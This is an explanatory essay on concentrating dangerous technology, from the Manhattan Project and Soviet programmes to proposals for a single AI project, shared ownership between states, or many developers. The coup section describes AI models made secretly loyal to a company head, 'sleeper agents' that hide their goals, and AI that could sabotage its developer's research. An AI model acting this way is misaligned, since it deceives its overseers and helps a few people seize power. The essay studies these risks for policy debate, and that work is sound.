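# Concentrating dangerous technology in few hands: historical precedents and what they mean for AI

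## What it means to concentrate a dangerous technology

A dangerous technology is concentrated to the extent that few institutions develop it, few people can use it, or few outsiders know what its developers are doing. Several governments concentrated such technologies heavily in the twentieth century. The United States built the first atomic bombs in a secret wartime project, the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme behind a civilian front, and British and American agencies kept most serious work on ciphers to themselves until the 1970s. The officials in charge generally believed that a secret known to few people would stay secret. Critics answered that secrecy also left mistakes uncorrected, because the people who might have objected to a risk did not know about it.

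The argument has come back with artificial intelligence (AI). A handful of companies now train systems that can find flaws in software and in the mathematics of encryption, and people disagree about who should build the next ones. Many of them cite the atomic bomb as a model or a warning. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) noted that almost every week somebody called for a new Manhattan Project, for cancer, solar power or cybersecurity, and that the phrase had become popular only after the fall of the Soviet Union. He thought few of the people using it had in mind the secrecy that shaped the original project.

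### Development, use and knowledge

A project can employ many people and still be concentrated. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) found from a once-secret personnel report that the project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944 and had made some 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Excluding those who joined after the war, he estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, helped to make the bombs. Yet the project was highly concentrated, since one organisation developed the bomb and one government could use it. According to Wellerstein, fewer than a dozen people had a say in wartime policy on the bomb, and the vast majority of the workforce did not know what the work was for. Managers practised compartmentalisation, giving each worker only the information needed for his or her task.

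Concentration of development concerns how many institutions could produce the technology independently. Concentration of use concerns how many people can use it, whether or not they could have made it. Concentration of knowledge concerns how many outsiders (legislators, courts, rival scientists, the press) know enough about the work to raise an objection. Accountability means that outsiders can learn what a programme does, demand reasons, and stop it or penalise those responsible. It depends most directly on concentration of knowledge, because outsiders can do none of these things if they have never heard of the programme.

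A technology can be concentrated by one of the three measures and not by another. The wartime bomb was a single secret project, whereas civil nuclear power has many operators in some thirty countries, working under published safety rules. But hardly anyone can run a reactor, so use is narrow even though knowledge is fairly widespread. A popular chatbot is made by one company and used by hundreds of millions of people, but outsiders may know little about how the company trained it or what it is training next.

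They do affect one another, though. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), describes two of these effects. Competing developers have a strong reason to sell their best systems quickly and cheaply that a sole developer lacks, so fewer developers tends to mean narrower use. Competitors also employ people with the skill and the motive to expose each other's malpractice, so fewer developers tends to mean that less of it becomes public. A government could counter both effects, for instance by letting many companies adapt and resell a single project's models. Forethought doubts that such arrangements would last, because a powerful project could later reverse the policies behind them, whereas competitors have to sell their systems and scrutinise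 each other to survive.

### Five closed programmes

A closed programme is a development effort whose work is hidden from the public and from most of the government or company that pays for it. The programme sizes below are rough, except for the American bomb project, whose personnel records survive.

| Programme | Country | Years | Who ran it | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | United States, with British and Canadian help | 1942–1946 | Army Corps of Engineers | 125,310 workers at peak and about 610,000 hires, by Wellerstein's count; $2 billion |
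| Plutonium complex at Mayak, in the Urals | Soviet Union | 1945 to about 1990 | First Chief Directorate, overseen by Lavrentiy Beria; from 1953 the Ministry of Medium Machine Building | Part of a bomb effort of about 600,000 people, on estimates that Wellerstein quotes |
| Biological weapons programme | Soviet Union | 1973–1992 in its largest form | Ministry of Defence, and Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation | Tens of thousands of staff |
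| Government Code and Cypher School, renamed GCHQ in 1946 | United Kingdom | 1919 to the present | Foreign Office for most of its history | Nine to ten thousand staff at the wartime peak |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | United States | 1952 to the present | Department of Defense | Tens of thousands of staff; the exact number is secret |

### What there is to concentrate in AI

Current AI models consist mainly of their weights, a very large collection of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the model performs well. Training takes months, specialist staff and warehouses full of chips, but anyone who copies the weights has the model without any of that, and needs only enough computing power to run it.

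The bomb was different in this respect. Wellerstein estimates that the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge, which produced the nuclear material, took around 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money, and the Los Alamos laboratory took 4 per cent. A spy who stole the laboratory's designs would still have had to build the plants. Proliferation, the spread of a dangerous technology to more states, groups or individuals, can therefore be much faster with AI once the weights have been stolen or released.

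Most leading companies keep their models' weights on computers they control and let customers send in requests, so they can refuse a request, cut off a user, restrict a model to chosen partners or withdraw it. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot take it back, although some licences limit what users may lawfully do with it. An unreleased model is used internally by its developer but not offered to the public.

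A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains models at or near the highest current capability. These developers increasingly use their own models in their research. *Leading AI companies*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, reported in October 2026 that the market value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling about every month. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to develop more capable AI models, repeated from one generation to the next. Each round begins when a company uses a newly trained model to help develop a stronger one, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed delaying that step. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) describes the proposed wait as initially 60 to 90 days after the model is trained.

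### How concentrated AI is in December 2026

AI development is concentrated in a small group of companies, and no single company controls it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five top developers, all American or American-owned, and estimates how much computing power each was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.6 million, Anthropic with 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory with 1 million and SpaceXAI with 0.6 million. The estimates are uncertain enough that Google DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI.

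The order is different for capability, and it can change within a month, but the same few companies keep filling the top places. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page ranks Anthropic's model of that name first of 74, with a score of 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second, and the best model from any other company is Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of the index, it reported that Google's best score was 50 and that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places.

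Chinese companies are the main competitors outside this group. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. The technical gap is smaller than the revenue gap. In October, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on one of the nine evaluations, a test of work at a computer's command line.

The use of AI computing power is less concentrated than its ownership. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used under half. There are enough chips elsewhere for others to attempt a large training run. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of the total, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the computing power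 they use, so they depend on a few owners.

Use is far more widespread. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, who can use a strong model but cannot inspect or alter it. Open-weight models give their users more freedom, but the question is how long the public has to wait for one with a given level of ability.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because a lag measured this way grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

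Other measurements put the best open models somewhat further behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. For cyber capabilities (finding and exploiting flaws in software), Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and put the cyber lag at four to seven months; its earlier internal tests had shown six to ten. The American standards agency NIST judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, but similar in cyber work to one from February 2026. On NIST's tests, open models are closer in cyber than in general ability, while Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than three to seven months.

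Measuring the lag in months can also understate the difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the Intelligence Index, 12 points below the leader. The best open model had been only 3 points behind on the previous version of the index, though part of the increase may be because the new version's tests are harder and more of them are private. Claude Fable 5.2 has since widened the gap to 19 points, if Kimi's October score still holds.

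An older capability can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Large open models still need powerful hardware, but the same collection includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year.

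All these lags are measured from the day a closed model became public, but the companies had their models before then. Knowledge is the measure on which AI most resembles the old closed programmes. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

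That silence has an ordinary security reason, since publishing the method would help attackers before defenders could change their systems. The companies also say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the government's new encryption standards. Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, but the timetable is one of the few clues they can examine for themselves. British and American authorities have aimed to complete the move to the newer encryption by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), while the two companies now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

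It is harder to say how far ahead the unreleased models are in general. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* uses a chart from the evaluation group METR to estimate that Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by about five points on a capability index between February and September 2026. This estimate is a forum author's reading of a single chart, and it covers only Anthropic. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that employees of both companies have voiced fears about unreleased models.

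### Three positions

People who agree on most of these facts still favor different policies. Some want a single project, either national or answerable to several states, to build the most advanced AI, so that no close rival pressures it to rush and only one set of weights needs guarding. Others want many developers and widely available capable models, usually with open weights, because they fear a monopoly over AI more than misuse by scattered users. A third group would leave the most advanced AI to a few companies but give outsiders the access and legal power to inspect them and, if necessary, stop them.

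The pace matters because developers are less cautious when they fear that a rival will finish first. Forethought expects that merging the Western projects would reduce racing among them. Yet its best guess, held with little confidence, is that the merger would do more harm than good because of the power it would place in one project. Much of the doubt is about facts, such as whether China would speed up in response, and whether a single, more valuable set of weights would draw attacks heavy enough to cancel the advantage of having less to defend.

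## The case for a single project, national or international

People who want a single AI project usually start from the race between companies. A company that delays a model to study a warning sign is the only one to lose customers and standing, while everyone benefits from its caution. The leading companies are so close together that one can lose its place by pausing for a few weeks. The United States as a whole could pause for longer, since the best Chinese models are some months behind. A merged project could use that lead for safety work, but a single American company can't, because another would overtake it first.

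A single project would also have one set of frontier weights to guard instead of five, and a government can guard them in ways that a company can't. It can run background checks through its security services, prosecute people who leak, and assign counter-intelligence officers to the site. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concluded that companies would need government help to keep their weights from the most capable foreign states. Some opponents of a national project accept this part of the argument. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) counts limited proliferation and a central ability to impose safeguards among a national project's advantages, though it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt frontier development altogether.

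Merging would also pool computing power. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the five leading American developers together had about three and a half times as much as OpenAI alone. Much of that capacity serves customers, so a merged project could not use all of it for research without cutting them off. But it could stop the companies from repeating each other's experiments and put far more computing power into safety research than any of them can spare now.

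Supporters also want decisions about AI to be made by people who answer to voters, who can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The best-known statement of the national case is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He compared leaving superintelligence to a start-up with having let Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expected the government to direct the AI companies through contracts and a good deal of pressure, much as the Pentagon directs Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than buy them outright.

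### From a slogan to the Genesis Mission

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). This was the first of 32 recommendations in its annual report, according to MeriTalk. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI work a "DX rating", its highest procurement priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others.

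This is a plan for buying AI quickly from several companies and has little in common with a merger. The companies would presumably keep their chips and weights, and the commissioners did not settle who would decide on release. Since several companies could hold contracts at once, they would continue to race each other. The commissioners' stated purpose was to win the race against other countries.

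The Department of Energy, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, took up the comparison a few months later. In February 2025 its secretary, Chris Wright, visited the Oak Ridge laboratory for an event hosted by OpenAI and nine national laboratories. More than 1,000 scientists at the event tested leading models on their own research problems. The department's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) quotes him as saying, "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project." That July he called the AI race "the second Manhattan project", The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reported.

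In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up science with AI, and put the Energy Department in charge. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but the two have little in common in substance. The mission's core is a shared platform that gives approved researchers supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models for particular sciences. The order does not merge any companies or give the government a say in when they release their models. It requires the energy secretary to write policies on the ownership and licensing of whatever the mission produces.

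The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions after one year. One, with 32 partners, applies AI to the design, licensing and operation of nuclear plants. Another aims to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electric grid in 24 hours. Outside partners supplied AI tools and computing worth $2.5 billion, far more than the $293 million the department offered in its main call for proposals in March 2026.

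The Genesis Mission's declared goal is to double American scientific productivity within a decade. Its director, Darío Gil, has spent months asking Congress for more money (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). He has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The Department of Energy has also asked researchers and companies for advice on building open-weight models (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*), which it would be unlikely to do if the government meant to guard frontier AI as a state secret.

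The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October 2026 is a task force that coordinates federal AI policy and dealings with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). It is not a national project either, although its name suggests a Manhattan Project for AI. Two years after the commission's report, the United States still has no single project.

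### Shares, seizure and compulsion

Public ownership would go further. Adam Thierer, who opposes it, distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns companies outright, from a "soft" kind, in which it takes shares or a cut of the profits. His essay *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) describes examples of the soft kind from both left and right. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. Senior Trump administration officials have held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing, according to press reports that Thierer cites.

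If the government owned half the shares in several competing AI companies, the companies would still hold the chips and weights. If the shares carried ordinary votes, the government could block decisions put to shareholders, but companies seldom hold a shareholder vote on releasing a product. The race would also continue, because although a common owner may want the companies to compete less fiercely, their managers would still be trying to beat one another.

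In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for seizing the companies outright because a few rich men should not control what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. He cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He also attacks a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair to the bill because a threshold for one regulatory power does not make smaller harms lawful. His complaint that a company is helping to write the limits on its own conduct is harder to dismiss.

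Some readers took the column as a call to bail out the industry. Three days later, Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing, unlike the French owners, whom the state paid heavily when it nationalised their companies in the 1980s. He proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

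The law would not easily allow that. The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills in 1952. But the government might not need to own the companies. The Act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and facilities, and compel companies to accept defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the government could use these powers to reserve so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this, particularly without the approval of Congress or the courts.

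### Who would decide inside a national project

In a large elected government, "the government decides" could mean that the president, a general or an obscure committee decides. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether to centralise, but she offers the most specific proposal for who should decide. She would have Congress create a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or reject the project's main decisions, especially training new models and expanding what existing models are allowed to do. Decisions about releasing models would fit naturally among these. Congress had no comparable body for the Manhattan Project.

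Because the board would depend on what the staff told it, much of her plan concerns how bad news would reach the board. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous capabilities. The level that triggers a report would be well below the level that triggers a pause, to give the board time to act. For emergencies, she suggests a copy of CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

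Staff who thought the project unsafe could use a dissent channel, where a surrogate would argue their case to keep them anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse wants this channel to resolve disputes as well as record them. Technical staff and leaders could each start an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, the project could continue only after making a positive case that the next stage was safe. An internal audit office would examine how managers handled risk, and a separate team that did not manage the risks would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

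These are sensible arrangements, and few AI companies have anything as strict, but almost all of the arrangements are internal to the project. A president who wanted the next model quickly could appoint a compliant board, and outsiders would struggle to notice because they could see none of the work. Congress could add outside protection mainly through the law that creates the board and through stronger protection for whistleblowers, which Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends.

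### Would a national project stagnate, or rush?

Thierer, a critic of a national project, expects it to cause stagnation. He sees markets as a process of discovery, in which many firms try different ideas and customers find out which ones work. Government owners, he argues, would replace that process with political choices about which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He also thinks the history of state control over communications technology shows dangers for free speech. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and general regulation.

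The complaint about political favour is strongest against the soft version, in which companies still compete but officials own part of some of them. It is weaker against a single project that handles only frontier training, which could leave thousands of firms free to build products on the results. One organisation can also pursue several methods at once. The Manhattan Project developed rival ways of producing bomb material in parallel, and Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each approach to AI safety because nobody yet knows which will work. But a project director can end a line of research that a competitor would have continued. Many supporters of a single project would accept some loss of speed because they think AI is moving too fast. Thierer disagrees with them about whether faster progress is good, which can't be settled by evidence about the efficiency of state enterprises.

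Barnett and Scher expect the opposite failure. In their scenario, the US government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development everywhere. To succeed, it would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep its models from terrorists, avoid a war, keep the AI itself under control and turn a technical lead into a decisive advantage over its rivals. Each month spent on safety would reduce the lead the plan depends on. Merging the American companies removes domestic competition, but it gives China a much stronger reason to hurry.

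Their risk ratings show what they think a merger would achieve. "Lock-in" here means a lasting harmful order, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| Scenario in Barnett and Scher | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Mutual threats of sabotage between states | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
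| Internationally agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

On this view, a national project greatly reduces misuse by outsiders but does nothing to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. It also makes war and lock-in more likely, the latter partly because the project's leaders might use it to seize power. The ratings are two researchers' judgements, not measurements. Someone who thinks the main danger is terrorists with AI-designed pathogens could accept every rating in the table and still choose a national project.

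Supporters can also reply that the project need not use its lead to go faster. Its leaders could promise in advance to stop at certain warning signs, and with no domestic rival they would lose less by stopping than any company would now. Whether they would keep the promise depends on how large the lead is and what they want from it. The public record on the second point favours Barnett and Scher. American officials have so far invoked the Manhattan Project as a reason to go faster. The commission asked for a programme to race to AGI, Wright promised at Oak Ridge that the United States would win the global AI race, and Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission opens with a race for technological dominance.

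The secrecy that protects the weights may also worsen the race with other countries. In the sabotage scenario, governments hold back partly because each can see roughly what the others are doing and could interfere if a rival came close to a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher note that this restraint requires security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let other states observe. A well-guarded national project would stop other governments from seeing its progress, and they may then assume it is close to a decisive advantage.

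### Shared ownership between states

A national project could race foreign rivals, and one way to avoid this is to include them in a joint project. Most proposals for doing so borrow from an existing organisation. People have been calling for a "CERN for AI" for about a decade, referring to the European particle physics laboratory founded in 1954. Another model is Intelsat, a consortium of states that built a worldwide satellite communications network from 1964. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes further and proposes a body that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

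The first two rows of the table below carry the actual rules of CERN and Intelsat over to AI.

| Design | Who owns the chips and weights | Who decides on release | What holds members to the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory on the CERN model | The laboratory, paid for by members in proportion to national income | A council in which each state has one vote | The council can expel a member, but members may leave or run their own projects |
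| Consortium on the Intelsat model | The consortium, in which members hold shares | A board whose votes follow investment | Members must consult the others before they set up a competing system |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | The consortium alone, for advanced AI | The consortium, which shares the benefits among members | Members ban all other advanced development on their territory |
| Halt under joint control | Existing owners could keep their chips, under monitoring; nobody may train a model above the limit | Nothing above the limit exists to release | Governments track specialised chips and enforce the limit |

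CERN is probably the least suitable of these models, though it is the most appealing. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. That requirement suits particle physics but not AI model weights, which a single theft could spread. CERN also has no monopoly, since member states may build any accelerator they can afford. A similar AI laboratory could give academics and smaller countries access to large-scale research, but it would add another developer without changing the race among the existing ones.

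Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) prefers Intelsat as a model because it handled a technology with obvious commercial and strategic value. The United States started with about 61 per cent of the votes, so it gave up little control by joining, and its allies got a share in a system they could not have built alone. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 limited any one member to 40 per cent of the votes. An American government might accept similar terms for AI, at least at first. But even if a consortium of American allies merged the Western projects, pooled their chips and shared the proceeds, its members would still be racing China, the competitor that worries them most. If China joined, the United States would have to share its most valuable technology with it, and the members would fight over control of the project because votes would be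 weighted by investment.

Members of the Multinational AGI Consortium would forbid all advanced AI development outside it, though companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. The consortium would put safety first and work under heavy security. In principle, this would give advocates of a single project everything they want, since a developer with no competitors can take as long as it likes. But Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis leave aside the hardest parts: whether states would agree to such a ban and what rules would enforce it. The one large attempt at something similar for nuclear technology, the Baruch Plan of 1946, never took effect.

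Enforcement would require governments to know where the world's advanced chips are and what they are used for. Governments able to stop everyone except the consortium could also stop the consortium, and some people would prefer that. Barnett and Scher want states to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor frontier AI and shut it down on demand. They want states to use it to halt frontier AI development worldwide until researchers could justify going further, which might take decades. They argue that even people who doubt that AI will escape human control should want the switch, because it would also help against terrorism and sudden threats to international stability.

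They concede that a halt would be hard to achieve, would delay AI's benefits and would not be a complete strategy. Many of their research questions concern whether the switch could work at all. Governments would need to decide how much computing power to monitor and how to respond to better training methods, which let developers reach the same ability with fewer chips. A limit that stopped dangerous training one year might permit it a few years later, so members would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research that makes training more efficient. Restrictions on research would be harder to verify, because inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can detect a new training method.

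## The case for many developers and wide access

A single project and an enforced halt both require someone with the power to stop everyone else from building advanced AI. Advocates of many developers think that power would be more dangerous than most of the threats it could prevent. They want several developers of roughly equal strength, and they want the public to have access to models nearly as good as the ones developers keep for themselves.

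Advocates of having many developers argue partly that rivals scrutinize one another. Most government inspectors know less than a competitor's staff, and competitors, unlike inspectors, can win customers by proving a rival's safety claim false.

Choice also protects users from depending on a single supplier. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that a flagship American model can become unavailable with little warning. If that happened, a hospital that had built its systems around the model would have to stop using them unless it could switch to another supplier or run a model on its own computers.

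The most important claim is that wide access limits any one group's power, because if several groups have similar models, none of them gains a capability that nobody else can counter. This is more convincing for cyberattacks than for engineered diseases. A defender with the same model may find a software flaw before an attacker does, but a second laboratory with the same skills offers little protection against a disease.

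### What would change if the Western projects merged

In a Forethought note on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one project with several on racing, the security of the weights and the concentration of power. They expect a merger to reduce racing at home, but perhaps by less than its supporters hope, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could slow separate companies down without a merger. Competition can also improve safety, since companies may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, or build safer products because customers want them. Customer demand only has this effect if customers can recognise a safer product. They can easily see that a chatbot is rude, but not that it would sabotage its developer's research.

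The intensity of the race with China depends mainly on the size of the American lead. A country that is far ahead can slow down later, so faster American progress now could mean less racing at the critical time, as Hadshar and Davidson point out. Merging the American projects might lengthen the lead by pooling chips, but it would also add bureaucracy and lose the new ideas that rival teams produce. China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the Americans, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause, however large its lead.

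The security case for merging projects is also mixed. A merged project would have fewer sets of weights to guard, but some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could be easier to break into than several small ones. A more valuable target might also attract serious attacks sooner, before its defences were ready. Instead of merging projects, the government could provide strong security to several companies or require it of them. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger is more likely to keep the weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the resources for a difficult theft and would have a stronger motive to attempt one.

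They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any present company and no domestic competitor. It would also be closer to the government, because the president's attention is limited and the White House could be more involved in a single project than in each of five companies. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the state would become less independent of it.

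This is why they lean against a merger. They fear that concentrated power could lead to a coup and a permanent dictatorship, or at least leave most people with little say in the future. They also think most of a merger's benefits are available without one, because regulation could moderate the domestic race and the government could help protect several sets of model weights.

Hadshar and Davidson list many ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a central project can be secure enough, or regulators will fail to slow the companies down. China may lack the chips to respond to an American merger. Most importantly, they may have compared the risks wrongly. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) below 10 per cent, and acknowledge that many people's estimates are higher. Someone who put it at 50 per cent could agree with everything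 they say about coups and still want a merger, provided it made that catastrophe much less likely.

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger is inevitable. Some people think it is and so favour planning it now, and Hadshar and Davidson agree that shaping it early would be better if it were. Rising training costs push towards fewer developers, though not necessarily towards one. If the total revenue from advanced AI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers can split the revenue equally and both cover their costs. Governments can get involved through contracts, without a merger.

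A harder case is a company that uses recursive self-improvement to get so far ahead that nobody can catch up. One proposal is that the government could make the leader sell cheap access to models close to its best. It could also make the leader sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) of its best one. These rules would limit the lead but not remove it, and selling weights to competitors would create more copies for thieves to steal.

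### How a small group could seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains that even dictators need soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their orders, and workers to keep the economy running. The risk that any of these groups will refuse limits what rulers can do. AI able to do these groups' work would remove that limit. The paper concerns AI systems far more capable than those of 2025, able to surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

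One risk factor is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. Forethought describes a scenario in which an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival country. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots might then obey an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. The head of state may have asked for obedient robots without planning a coup, because any leader finds obedience convenient.

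AI could also be secretly loyal to one person. If the head of an AI company replaced most of the research staff with obedient AI systems, he could order them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models could do the same to the generation after. An army might eventually buy one that had passed every test. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

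The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the best models for themselves, citing security or productivity, and run millions of copies. The copies could design autonomous weapons without human engineers who might alert the public, or take control of military robots already in service. They could also look for legal loopholes and write propaganda. The plotters would not need to defeat a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Exclusive access also makes it easier to plant secret loyalties in the models, because outsiders with weaker models would struggle to detect them.

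Competition helps most against exclusive access. It also lets governments buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one corrupted model would not control every weapon. But Forethought considers the risk serious even with several equally capable companies, because a chief executive with four competitors can still give his own models secret orders. The report therefore also recommends audits of models, training data and code, security that restricts even senior executives, and a rule that no one person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It advises against centralising development unless necessary to reduce other risks.

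The report describes how such a coup could happen but does not establish how likely one is. Open and secret loyalties become most dangerous once armies and governments have handed a great deal of work to AI, which may take many years. Exclusive access does not depend on that handover, and it already exists in a mild form whenever a developer uses a better model than it sells.

### Resilience instead of containment

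Some defenders of wide access are less worried about a sudden seizure of power. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that work even when the wrong people have a good model. They call this resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become the central one, with alignment as one part of a broader set.

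Kapoor and Narayanan make this argument more fully in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that develops a proposal from their earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They object that non-proliferation relies on a single chokepoint. For nuclear weapons, that chokepoint is enriched uranium. Although it is hard to make, governments have still needed treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force to control it. They argue that AI has no equivalent because the main techniques are widely known and competitors catch up within months.

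Supporters of a single project would answer that advanced chips are a chokepoint. Kapoor and Narayanan accept chip export controls as a modest way to keep a national lead, but think they do little to keep dangerous capabilities from the public. Both sides have a point, because a chip shortage limits who can train a frontier model far more than who can run a released one.

To contain AI for longer than a few months, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, and perhaps paid access to closed ones too. It might need to license each release and control where researchers can work. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that such powers would grow with each advance and become permanent. They also think containment could make the eventual shock worse. If one discovery suddenly made powerful models cheap to train, a society that had relied on keeping them scarce would have few other defences. Narayanan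 adds in lecture slides that many proposed defences against superintelligence concentrate corporate and government power, and so make society less resilient.

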